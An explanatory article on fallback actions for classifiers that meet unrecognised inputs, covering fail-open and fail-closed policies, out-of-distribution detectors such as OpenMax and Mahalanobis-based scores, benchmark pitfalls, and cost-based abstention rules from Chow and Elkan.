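# Fallback actions for unrecognised inputs and the value judgements built into them

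## What happens when an AI system meets an input outside its categories?

Much of what AI systems do is sorting. An email program sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, a driverless car's software sorts the shapes around it into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and a hospital program sorts scans by disease. Such a program is called a classifier. Engineers build one by choosing a list of categories, collecting examples of each, and adjusting a model (a mathematical function with many tunable numbers) until its answers on those examples are mostly right. In use, the classifier also encounters things that are not on the list. An unrecognised input is one that the system cannot reliably place in any of its categories. The fallback action is what the whole system does when it receives such an input.

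### The closed list

Given an input, the model computes a score for every category on its list, a number that is higher the better the input fits. An ordinary classifier reports the category with the highest score. Many classifiers first turn the raw scores $z$ into probabilities with a formula called softmax,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which makes every result positive and makes the results add up to one. Suppose three categories get raw scores of 4, 1 and 1. Softmax turns these into about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −9 give exactly the same percentages, because only the differences between scores affect the result. An input that fits all three categories badly can therefore come out looking as certain as one that fits the first category well. The whole 100% goes to the listed categories, and nothing is left over for "something else".

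This design rests on the closed-world assumption that every category the model will meet in use was already there in training. *Open Horizons* (2025) illustrates it with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The assumption is harmless as long as every photograph shows one of the ten. If the same model is shown a bicycle, it will still return one of the ten, because it has no other answer available. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe always returning a prediction as both the key function of such models and a drawback.

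The alternative is open-set recognition, in which the system can also answer "none of these". According to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026), many programs that classify text still work under closed-world assumptions, although a customer typing to a chatbot can ask for anything. Language models that write free text have no short list of categories, but their developers face a related problem. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* that chatbot developers struggle to detect questions the model is not equipped to answer.

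### A door that opens by face recognition

An office building with 400 staff might have a door that opens by face recognition. The model has converted a stored photograph of each employee into a string of numbers. When someone stands in front of the camera, the model does the same with the new face and measures how closely it resembles each of the 400. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the standard rule, under which the system accepts the person as the closest match if the highest similarity reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects them as unknown.

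The system can make three kinds of mistake under this rule. It can accept a stranger as an employee (a false acceptance), label an employee as unknown (a false rejection), or accept an employee under a colleague's name (a misidentification). Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common, so whoever sets it needs to judge how bad each mistake is.

A loss function expresses how bad each error is as a number. The simplest version assigns 1 to any error and 0 to any correct answer, which treats letting a burglar in and keeping an accountant waiting as equally bad. An asymmetric loss might assign 100 to the first error and 1 to the second. One can calculate where the threshold should lie from these numbers and the probability of each error, provided the probabilities can be trusted. A score is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies,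 so nine in ten of the faces given a 90% chance of being a true match are true matches. A similarity score of 0.9 measures only resemblance, so it does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of a true match.

Strictness also reduces coverage, the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer instead of abstaining. If 1,000 people approach the door in a week and the system names 950 of them, coverage is 95%. A higher threshold would usually make the names more reliable but leave more people unnamed and outside.

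### Novel and ambiguous inputs

A courier who has never worked in the building walks up to the camera. The system has no category for the courier's face, so it is a novel input. Later, two sisters arrive who both work there and look very alike. In poor light, the camera's picture of the elder scores 0.71 against her own photograph and 0.70 against her sister's. Her picture is an ambiguous input because it is of a familiar kind but fits two known categories about equally well.

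The sister's name is on the closed list, so a guess has roughly an even chance of being right, but any name the system gives the courier will be wrong. A threshold of 0.60 would probably catch the courier but not the sister, who scores well above it and may be given the wrong name. To catch her case, the system would also have to compare the two best scores with each other. Whether the mix-up matters depends on what the name is used for. It makes no difference at the door if the lock opens for either sister, but it matters a good deal if the police later want to know who was in the building.

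Ruggieri and Pugnana give a medical example close to the sisters' case, in which a doctor holds back a diagnosis because the test results contradict one another. For novelty, they cite a system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training data. The two problems also have different remedies. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data will not separate two categories that overlap in everything the system measures. The system needs a new measurement, such as the sister's badge. Novelty has more causes, including the gaps in every training set, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and inputs built to mislead the model. More examples can fix some of these problems, for instance if the courier enrols.

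### "Unknown" is an output, and the door still has to do something

Engineers who add a reject option give the model one extra possible output. Hendrickx and colleagues write it as an empty-set sign, ∅, which appears in place of a prediction whenever a second component, the rejector, finds the prediction too risky. There the mathematics stops. The sign ∅ moves no bolt. Some other part of the system, often a few lines of ordinary software wired to a lock, turns "unknown" into an event that happens to a person, and the same output can lead to very different events:

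- Guess: the door opens and the log records the name of the closest match, however poor.
- Ignore: the system discards the picture and waits for the next face, leaving the bolt as it was.
- Stop: the reader shuts down until a technician resets it, and nobody can use it in the meantime.
- Block: the bolt stays shut and the log records a failed attempt.
- Permit: the bolt opens although the system has matched nobody.
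- Ask a person: a guard sees the picture and decides. The technical literature calls this deferring.

If the door is normally locked, "ignore" and "block" both keep the courier out. But if the door is normally unlocked during office hours and the camera's only job is to lock it against trouble, "ignore" lets the courier in. When a system does nothing, the outcome depends on the state someone arranged beforehand.

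Asking a person often helps. In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft recommends that a system switch to another automated method or to a human when its uncertainty reaches a set level. It also notes that this can go wrong because the handover comes too late, the signal is unclear, or the person taking over cannot tell what to do next. At the door, the guard may also be on a break, so the designer still has to decide whether the door opens or stays shut after thirty seconds without a reply.

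### An ordinary day and a fire

A fail-closed policy blocks whatever the system does not recognise, and a fail-open policy permits it. At a door controlled by face recognition, the harm each policy does on an ordinary day depends on how often the system errs. In March 2026 Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported results from face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An algorithm that ranked 112th in one category, among more than 350 submitted, failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of photographs of the same person when set to accept one in a million comparisons between different people. Those tests compare one photograph with one other, whereas the door system searches a list, so the figures transfer only roughly. At that rate, if 400 employees each come in four times a day, the system would wrongly refuse them about 17 times daily. A stranger,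 compared with 400 photographs, would have about one chance in 2,500 of matching somebody.

Under fail-closed, almost every stranger stays outside, but about 17 employees a day have to walk round to reception. *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), the US Defense Department's design criteria for electronic security systems, warns that missions cannot succeed if authorised staff are regularly unable to get into their workplace. Under fail-open, the 17 employees lose no time, but the other 2,499 strangers in every 2,500 also get in, so the lock no longer keeps strangers out. Fail-open therefore makes little sense as an everyday policy for a door with a list of permitted people, and builders keep it for faults and emergencies.

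Suppose the building then catches fire. Smoke obscures people's faces, some hold cloths over their mouths, and the power may fail. Nearly every input is now unrecognised. If the door also controls the way out, the fail-closed setting that led to 17 short walks in the morning now traps people inside. A refusal does more harm than it did that morning, although the model and the threshold have not changed.

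Regulators took this choice away from lock installers long ago. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees in US workplaces be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. The door must also have no device that could restrict escape if the device fails. Mental, penal and correctional facilities are exempt only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting the occupants out. In Britain, the police guidance site ProtectUK describes access systems with a set response to a fire alarm, such as unlocking doors automatically.

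That settles how people get out, but not how rescuers get in. The camera will rarely receive an input as unfamiliar as a firefighter in a breathing mask. The London Fire Brigade notes that a security door can significantly delay its crews, with unacceptable danger to life and property. Unlocking the door from the outside whenever the alarm sounds would help them, but it would also help a thief who knows how to set off the alarm. The US National Institutes of Health, whose buildings include animal research and biocontainment facilities, sets different rules for different rooms. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) requires doors to hazardous or high-value areas to stay locked from the outside when the power fails, provided people can still get out. Doors where rescuers need quick entry may unlock. The fire service can open the others with a key, an access card or a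 tool.

That bulletin's vocabulary can mislead readers from computing. For locksmiths, "fail safe" means that the door is unlocked without power, and "fail secure" means that it is locked. "Safe" refers to the safety of people who need to get through the door.

### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

In computer security, the "safe" default is the opposite one, to refuse access, and this usage goes back at least to 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published that year by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for guarding stored information against unauthorised use. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. The designer lists the conditions for access, and anyone who doesn't meet them is refused. The opposite design lists the people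 to keep out and admits everyone else. Our courier, who is on neither list, would be refused under the first design and admitted under the second.

They give two reasons for refusing access by default. First, the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, mistakes are found sooner. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in an intruder, who has no reason to report it.

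This second argument is strong even if intrusion is not always worse than refusal, but it assumes that a wrongly refused person can complain, that somebody will listen, and that the harm can then be undone. A researcher locked out of a file in 1975 could telephone the computer centre. A person trapped behind a locked door in a fire also discovers the error quickly, but discovering it does not help them. Saltzer and Schroeder knew that refusal can be a harm, and their list of security violations includes preventing an authorised user from reaching information. Yet they describe the result of a mechanism that fails by refusing as "a safe situation". That was a reasonable ranking of the two errors for the computers they had in mind, and they presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

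The ranking has since become standard practice. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists "failing open" as a defect and cites the 1975 paper. It defines the defect as falling back to a state less secure than the other options available, so it compares the options only by security. One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting every message to all machines. The network keeps running, but an eavesdropper can read the traffic. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional" and reduce administration and support costs. A hospital whose monitors depend on that network could argue that keeping it running matters more than security.

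Sometimes the ranking comes about without anyone arguing for it. NIH mentions that fail-secure locks typically use less electricity, since they need power only to unlock, while fail-safe locks draw it continuously. An installer who picks the fail-secure model to save on the electricity bill may never have thought about fires or burglars. But when the power fails, the door will stay locked, which prioritises keeping thieves out over letting firefighters in. If the same is true of systems that sort patients, pedestrians and benefit claims, their fallback actions rank harms whether or not anyone intended them to.

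## How does a system detect that an input is unfamiliar?

A system must mark an input as unrecognised before it can start a fallback action. The office door system used a similarity threshold to do this. Other detectors also compute a number that tends to differ between familiar and novel inputs, then compare it with a threshold. They differ in how they get the number and in which novel inputs they miss. Researchers often call novel inputs "out-of-distribution", meaning that they do not come from the same source as the training data.

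### Open space

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They separate known classes, which supply training examples, from unknown classes, which appear only later. In one of their examples, a program learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. Each picture is converted into a list of measurements, which locates it as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. A common type of classifier draws a flat boundary through this space, with the dogs on one side and the frogs and birds on the other. Everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon also falls on that side, because no training example led the program to draw a second boundary that would exclude it.

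The region far from all training examples is open space. Nobody has good grounds for any label there, so every part of it that the classifier calls "dog" adds to what Scheirer and colleagues call open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier labels $x$ "dog" and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples of dogs. The fraction is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space. A flat boundary makes this risk high. If the training examples fit inside a ball of radius 1 and the larger ball has radius 10, the risk is about $1 - 1/10^2$, or 99%, in two dimensions, and it gets closer to 100% with each added dimension.

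A program could bring the risk down to zero by never answering "dog". Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a trade-off, in which the best classifier minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training examples and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how heavily that error counts. A tight boundary around the known dogs keeps out the raccoon, but it also keeps out a dog in an unusual pose. The training data cannot supply the right value of $\lambda_r$, since they contain nothing from the open space. Somebody has to choose it.

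### A threshold on the highest probability

The simplest detector needs only the softmax probabilities that most classifiers already compute. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) presented it as a baseline for later methods to beat. Softmax converts the classifier's raw scores into probabilities, and the detector treats the input as unknown if the highest probability falls below a set threshold.

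The main weakness of using a threshold on softmax probabilities is that an input that fits every category badly can get the same high probability as one that fits well, and in that case no threshold can separate them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest probability it gave any digit averaged 91%. The method still worked fairly well because real digits usually scored higher.

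AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen known input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The AUROC was 90% for digits against noise. It was 75% when a program that sorts newsgroup posts into 15 topics received posts on five other topics, and 61% when a program that labels parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text received words from blogs.

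AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a working detector uses only one. A second measure, FPR95, evaluates the detector at a single threshold. *MM++* (2026) states the usual rule, which is to choose the threshold at which the system accepts 95% of known inputs. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. A "false positive" here is an unknown input accepted as known.

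By this measure, softmax thresholding misses many unfamiliar inputs. *AOE* (2026) reports that classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accepted 48% of unknown pictures similar to the known ones and 32% of dissimilar ones. Classifiers for CIFAR-100, a companion collection with 100 classes, accepted 55% and 59% respectively.

A low top probability can also mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it resembles more than one known class. If the door used softmax, the elder sister's picture would split the probability between two names and fall below the threshold. The courier might look slightly more like one employee than the rest, which could be enough for a high probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) therefore describes this kind of thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

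### OpenMax

Their alternative, OpenMax, adds "unknown" to the list of categories and scores it using the pattern of raw scores across all the other categories. A picture of a hammerhead shark scores high for "hammerhead", fairly high for other sharks and for whales, and low for baseballs. An unfamiliar object may also score high for "hammerhead", but its other scores often won't fit that pattern.

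Engineers prepare the detector once, after they have trained the network:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their lists of raw scores.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and keep the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiments).
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to them. This curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It gives a probability $F(d)$ that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for that class.

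When a new image arrives, the program does the following:

4. Rank the classes by raw score, and measure the image's distance from the average of each of the top ten.
5. Multiply the raw score $v_i$ of the class at rank $i$ by a weight $\omega_i = 1 - \frac{10-i}{10}F_i(d_i)$, which shrinks as the distance becomes more extreme.
6. Give everything removed in this way to the "unknown" category, whose score becomes $v_0 = \sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$.
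7. Apply softmax to the longer list. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The algorithm as printed in the paper has the exponential part of the Weibull curve where step 5 has $F$. That would penalise typical images, and the paper's text describes the version given here.)

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle gets raw scores of 6 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for ship. Softmax alone gives "truck" about 98%. If the photograph lies so far from the average truck that $F = 0.95$, the weight for "truck" is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.145$. The truck score falls to 0.87, and the other 5.13 goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" about 93% and "truck" about 1%, even with the other two scores uncorrected.

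Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, using a network trained on 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Of these images, 50,000 showed known categories and 15,000 came from categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped. The remaining 15,000 were "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only as measured by distances between lists of raw scores. OpenMax still accepts an unknown object that produces nearly the same scores as a known one, and they found that it is unlikely to reject a close relative of a known class, such as another kind of shark. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances caught more unknown images but also rejected more known ones.

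Researchers still build on OpenMax. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify drones by their radio signals. They generate artificial signals to stand in for unknown drones, retrain the network's last layer on these signals, and then fit Weibull curves as OpenMax does. With 25 types of drone, they report 95.12% accuracy when every type is known and 96.08% in the open-set test.

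### Distances to every class

Many current detectors read the network one step earlier, at the layer just before the raw scores. The values there, called features, describe the image in several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, start from a 2025 method called Mahalanobis++. It first scales each feature list $\phi(x)$ to length one, giving $\hat\phi(x)$. It then computes a squared distance to the average $\mu_c$ of every known class $c$:

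$$d_c(x) = \left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\hat\phi(x)-\mu_c\right)\right\rVert^2$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the features of known images vary around their class averages. Dividing by it makes a deviation count for more in directions where known images hardly vary. Mahalanobis++ uses the smallest of these distances as its score, so an image far from every class looks novel. Lee and Kang also use the spread of the distances, in a score they call VarRatio:

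$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

The score is high when an image is far from every class and about equally far from each. With three classes, an image at squared distances of 1, 9 and 11 is close to one class and scores −2.9, while an image at 8, 9 and 10 is about equally far from all three and scores 2.5. The method needs the training images and their labels but no examples of unknown images.

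VarRatio did better than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks that Lee and Kang tested. Its AUROC averaged 89% when the known classes were ImageNet's 1,000 and 81% when they were CIFAR-100's. The CIFAR-100 figure is only slightly above the 78% to 80% that *AOE* reports for plain softmax thresholding on that dataset, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that distance methods cannot reliably detect novel inputs with ordinary features, because these fall within or near the dense regions of known classes. A detector that measures only the nearest distance, like the door's similarity threshold, also misses ambiguous inputs such as the elder sister's picture. Engineers can add a second test to catch these, as in OpenMax.

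### Which unknowns the tests contain

Researchers cannot test a detector on every input it might receive. Scheirer and colleagues recommend keeping some classes out of training and using them as stand-ins for the unknown, so a person still picks the "unknown" classes. Most current studies use OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that divides its test sets into "near" sets, whose pictures resemble the known classes, and "far" sets, whose pictures do not.

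Two detectors show how much this division matters. Both use a vision-language model, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) compares each picture with phrases for the known categories and for things outside them. *TINS* (2026) learns meanings outside those categories while the system is in use.

| Detector | Known classes | Unknown pictures | AUROC | FPR95 |
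|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, from *AOE* | CIFAR-10 | near, average | 88.0% | 48.2% |
| Softmax threshold, from *AOE* | CIFAR-10 | far, average | 90.7% | 31.7% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| *TINS* | ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | 81.4% | 61.7% |
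| *TINS* | ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | 99.9% | 0.2% |

At the setting that accepts 95% of known pictures, TINS lets through about 2 in 1,000 pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but 617 in 1,000 from SSB-hard, so the first figure alone would be misleading. The averaging method also affects results. Lee and Kang found that averaging the near and far groups first, instead of all test sets equally, moved their CIFAR-100 results by more than one percentage point.

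Researchers also disagree about what counts as unknown. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in appearance from a change in meaning. If a program has learned "dog" and "cat", a dog in a raincoat is an unusual example of a known class, while a fox belongs to a new one. A good system should name the dog and reject the fox. *MM++*, however, includes ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C among its near unknowns. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of ImageNet's own categories, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. A detector therefore does well on that test by rejecting unusual examples of known classes, such as the dog in the raincoat. *MM++* also counts the NINCO dataset as far, whereas OpenOOD counts it as near.

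Whether an input counts as unfamiliar often depends on the list of categories. Researchers use the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as sources of unfamiliar inputs for each other, so the same picture is familiar or novel depending on which list the experimenter started from. Whether a fox counts as a kind of dog depends on the purpose of the classification, which can't be determined from the picture.

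The choice of test unknowns matters more when engineers also use them to build the detector. They commonly fit the detector on half of the pictures in an unknown dataset and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with a stricter procedure, in which the detector is fitted without any pictures from the test dataset. Most of the detector's apparent skill under the common procedure came from recognising the particular dataset it was fitted on. A simple linear fit on the features reached an AUROC of 98.9% on ImageNet under the common procedure and 91.7% under the strict one. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below VarRatio, a method that uses no unknown pictures.

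They trace the loss to geometry. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement of unknown dataset $t$ from the known images, and $\theta_t$ the angle between it and the average displacement of the other unknown datasets. On a scale of how well a score separates two groups, the loss is

$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Unknowns lie in different directions. If they all lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and a detector fitted on one dataset would work on the rest. Across 274 combinations of network and detector input, the formula's ranking of the losses almost exactly matched the measured ranking (a rank correlation of 0.973). The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset barely inflated the results.

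The unknown classes used to test a detector can easily influence its design. In each of three datasets, Zhao and colleagues randomly declared half the classes unknown, then chose the detector's settings using a validation set that included a fifth of the samples from those unknown classes. The resulting thresholds were 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9. An operator whose unknown inputs come from a different source cannot tell which of these thresholds would suit, if any.

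### When unknowns are rare

AUROC and FPR95 stay the same however common unknown inputs are, but the meaning of a rejection does not. Take a detector that catches 95% of unknown inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. Over 10,000 inputs, the results depend heavily on the share of unknowns:

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Unknown inputs rejected | Known inputs rejected | Rejections that are truly unknown |
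|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

If 1% of inputs are unknown, about five in six of the inputs this detector rejects will be familiar ones. This detector is also much better than those in the near results above. A detector that caught only 38% of unknowns, as TINS does on SSB-hard, would be right in about 7% of its rejections at the same 1% share. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised this difficulty in 2016 and reported a second measure that does change with the share of unknowns.

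The example rejects 5% of known inputs because it follows the FPR95 convention, and a different threshold would change that figure. At the office door, a 5% rejection rate would mean 80 wrongly refused entries a day, against about 17 at the setting used in the US government's face recognition tests. FPR95 fixes the share of known people refused and lets the number of strangers admitted vary, whereas the government tests fix the rate of false acceptances and then count how many genuine matches fail. Neither threshold is based on weighing the harm of refusing known people against the harm of admitting strangers in a particular building.

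Nor can the system learn the share of unknowns from its training data, which contain none, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out. Someone has to assume a value. Erlygin and colleagues make this assumption explicit in the mixed-prior method that gives their paper its name. Before looking at the input, the method assigns a probability $\beta$ to "unknown" and divides the rest equally among the $K$ known classes. After seeing the features $z$, it computes

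$$P_0 = \frac{\beta\, p(z \mid \text{unknown})}{\beta\, p(z \mid \text{unknown}) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(z \mid i)}$$

as the probability that the input is unknown. The prior is "mixed" because known identities are separate items on a list, while unknown ones form a continuous range of possible faces or voices.

The table above is a simple case of the same calculation. That detector is 19 times as likely to reject an unknown input as a known one (95% against 5%). With $\beta$ at 0.5, a rejection therefore gives a 95% probability that the input is unknown, but with $\beta$ at 0.01 it gives 16%. Erlygin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 in all their experiments and report that earlier work found the model robust to this choice. That is plausible for ranking inputs by $P_0$, since changing $\beta$ multiplies the odds for every input by the same factor without changing their order,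 but the probability itself does depend on $\beta$. A guard who reads "95% likely to be a stranger" would be badly misled if only one person in a hundred is a stranger.

The method then scores the risk of the system's decision. For an accepted input, the risk is the probability that it is unknown plus the probability that it belongs to a different known class. For a rejected input, the risk is $1 - P_0$. The method adds a penalty for rejections that may result from a poor picture, because a blurred photograph of an employee may not match any known person. The final score adds these components using four weights, and the operator can use it to see which decisions a person should check first.

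Equal weights scored 0.44 on a face recognition benchmark, against 0.83 for weights tuned on validation data, on a scale where 0 is a random ordering of the decisions and 1 is a perfect one. But tuning favours whichever error is more common in the validation data. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, nearly all errors were false rejections. Tuning raised the AUROC for detecting these from 0.53 to 0.90, but lowered the AUROC for detecting false acceptances from 0.77 to 0.20, far below the chance level of 0.5. False acceptances were so rare that they barely affected the tuning objective, however much harm they might do. Erlygin and colleagues note that an operator could instead tune the weights to reflect how harmful each error would be in its own setting.

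### What training data cannot teach

Better detectors will not remove the need for such assumptions. Fang and colleagues studied whether any algorithm that learns only from known inputs can come close to the best possible detector, whatever unknown inputs come later. They proved that no algorithm can if known and unknown inputs may overlap, and that for many kinds of model this holds even when they never overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. They also proved that success is possible in some cases, for instance when unknown images clearly differ from the known ones in label and style.

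Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They removed all restrictions on the type of model and let the algorithm use any number of examples, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection was still impossible in general, even when known and unknown inputs did not overlap. Any finite set of known examples is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing inputs into known and unknown, and a point between two training examples may be known under one division and unknown under another.

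Suppose every unknown input is guaranteed to lie more than a distance $\tau$ from every possible known one. Any input within $\tau$ of a training example is therefore known, so a detector can accept everything inside a ball of radius $\tau$ around each example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and the balls cover more of the known region as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this kind of procedure eventually succeeds. If the known inputs also fit within a region of limited size, one can work out in advance how many examples will be enough.

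They suggest that practical detectors may do well because benchmark data have these convenient properties. The poor results on near unknowns fit that explanation, since those pictures leave little or no gap. An engineer cannot measure $\tau$ from the training set, however large it is, because the gap depends on inputs that have not yet arrived. To set it, the engineer must assume how much future unfamiliar inputs will differ from the training data.

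## How do the costs of errors decide when to abstain?

Decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, shows how to calculate the threshold at which a system should abstain. A model can supply the probabilities for this calculation, but the costs must come from someone who knows what happens after the system answers or abstains.

### Chow's rule

The basic result comes from the early years of machine reading, when worn type and electrical noise often made characters hard for machines to identify. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the design with the lowest expected cost, given a "preassigned" function that measures the consequences of each decision.

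In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $d$. Let $p_{\max}$ be the probability of the likeliest category. If the machine answers with that category, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$, so answering has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the character is. The machine should therefore abstain when $d < 1 - p_{\max}$, which is the same as

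$$p_{\max} < 1 - d$$

Suppose a smudged numeral is a 7 with probability 80%, a 1 with probability 15% and something else with probability 5%. If an error costs 1, answering "7" has an expected cost of 0.2. The machine should therefore abstain if the cost of asking a clerk, $d$, is 0.1, but answer if it is 0.3.

The rule picks the option with the lower expected cost for every input, so no other rule has a lower average cost if the probabilities are right. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule and notes that the relative costs set the threshold.

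*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) points out that, with an error cost of 1, a system should reject everything if $d$ is below 0 and nothing if $d$ is above 1. The range of $d$ that leaves a choice is narrower than this, because the most likely of $K$ categories has a probability of at least $1/K$. The system therefore never abstains once $d$ reaches $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.5 for two categories.

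### Where the price of abstaining comes from

Two post offices might use the same reading machine on the same kind of mail. In one, a clerk at the next desk reads each rejected envelope within seconds. In the other, rejected envelopes go by van to another town and arrive two days late. The right value of $d$ is much higher in the second office. But the images and their correct labels are alike in both, so a method that learns only from those would have to give both offices the same value.

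Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, observes that an application may suggest the costs of errors, but that the costs of rejection are "generally unknown". Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that a reject cost is hard to define when its physical units differ from those of the error cost. For example, a hospital might count errors in missed tumours and abstentions in hours of a radiologist's time, and somebody would have to decide how many hours are equivalent to one missed tumour.

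Hu proposes a method that needs no stated costs. It chooses the thresholds that maximise mutual information, a measure of how much the system's output reduces uncertainty about the true category. Hu calls the result objective, and it may be a sensible starting point when nobody can state any costs. But if the probabilities matched, the method would set the same thresholds for telling people from plastic bags as for telling ripe plums from unripe ones. It still gives errors different weights, which depend on how common each category is and not on the harm the errors cause.

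### When one error is worse than the other

Chow's simple version gives all errors the same cost. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out what changes when the costs differ. Suppose a system has two possible actions, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is positive. A false positive (treating a negative case as positive) costs $c_{FP}$, and a false negative (treating a positive case as negative) costs $c_{FN}$.

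Acting as if the case is positive has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Acting as if it is negative has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. The first is smaller when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the system should treat a case as positive whenever the probability that it is positive is at least 1/10. The system should therefore often act as though the less likely category were the true one. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

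The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%, so a single threshold would be wrong for most payments.

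### An unclear object on the road

Many systems have a third action that commits them to neither category, such as asking a person or taking another measurement. If it costs $r$ whatever the case turns out to be, the system should choose whichever of three numbers is smallest:

- act as negative, at an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$
- act as positive, at an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$
- abstain, at a cost of $r$

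Acting as negative beats abstaining when $p < r/c_{FN}$. Acting as positive beats it when $p > 1 - r/c_{FP}$. The system should abstain between those two values, provided that there is anything between them. That is so when

$$r < \frac{c_{FP}\,c_{FN}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Hu credits this condition to Pietraszek. If abstaining costs more than the condition allows, one of the other actions is always at least as good.

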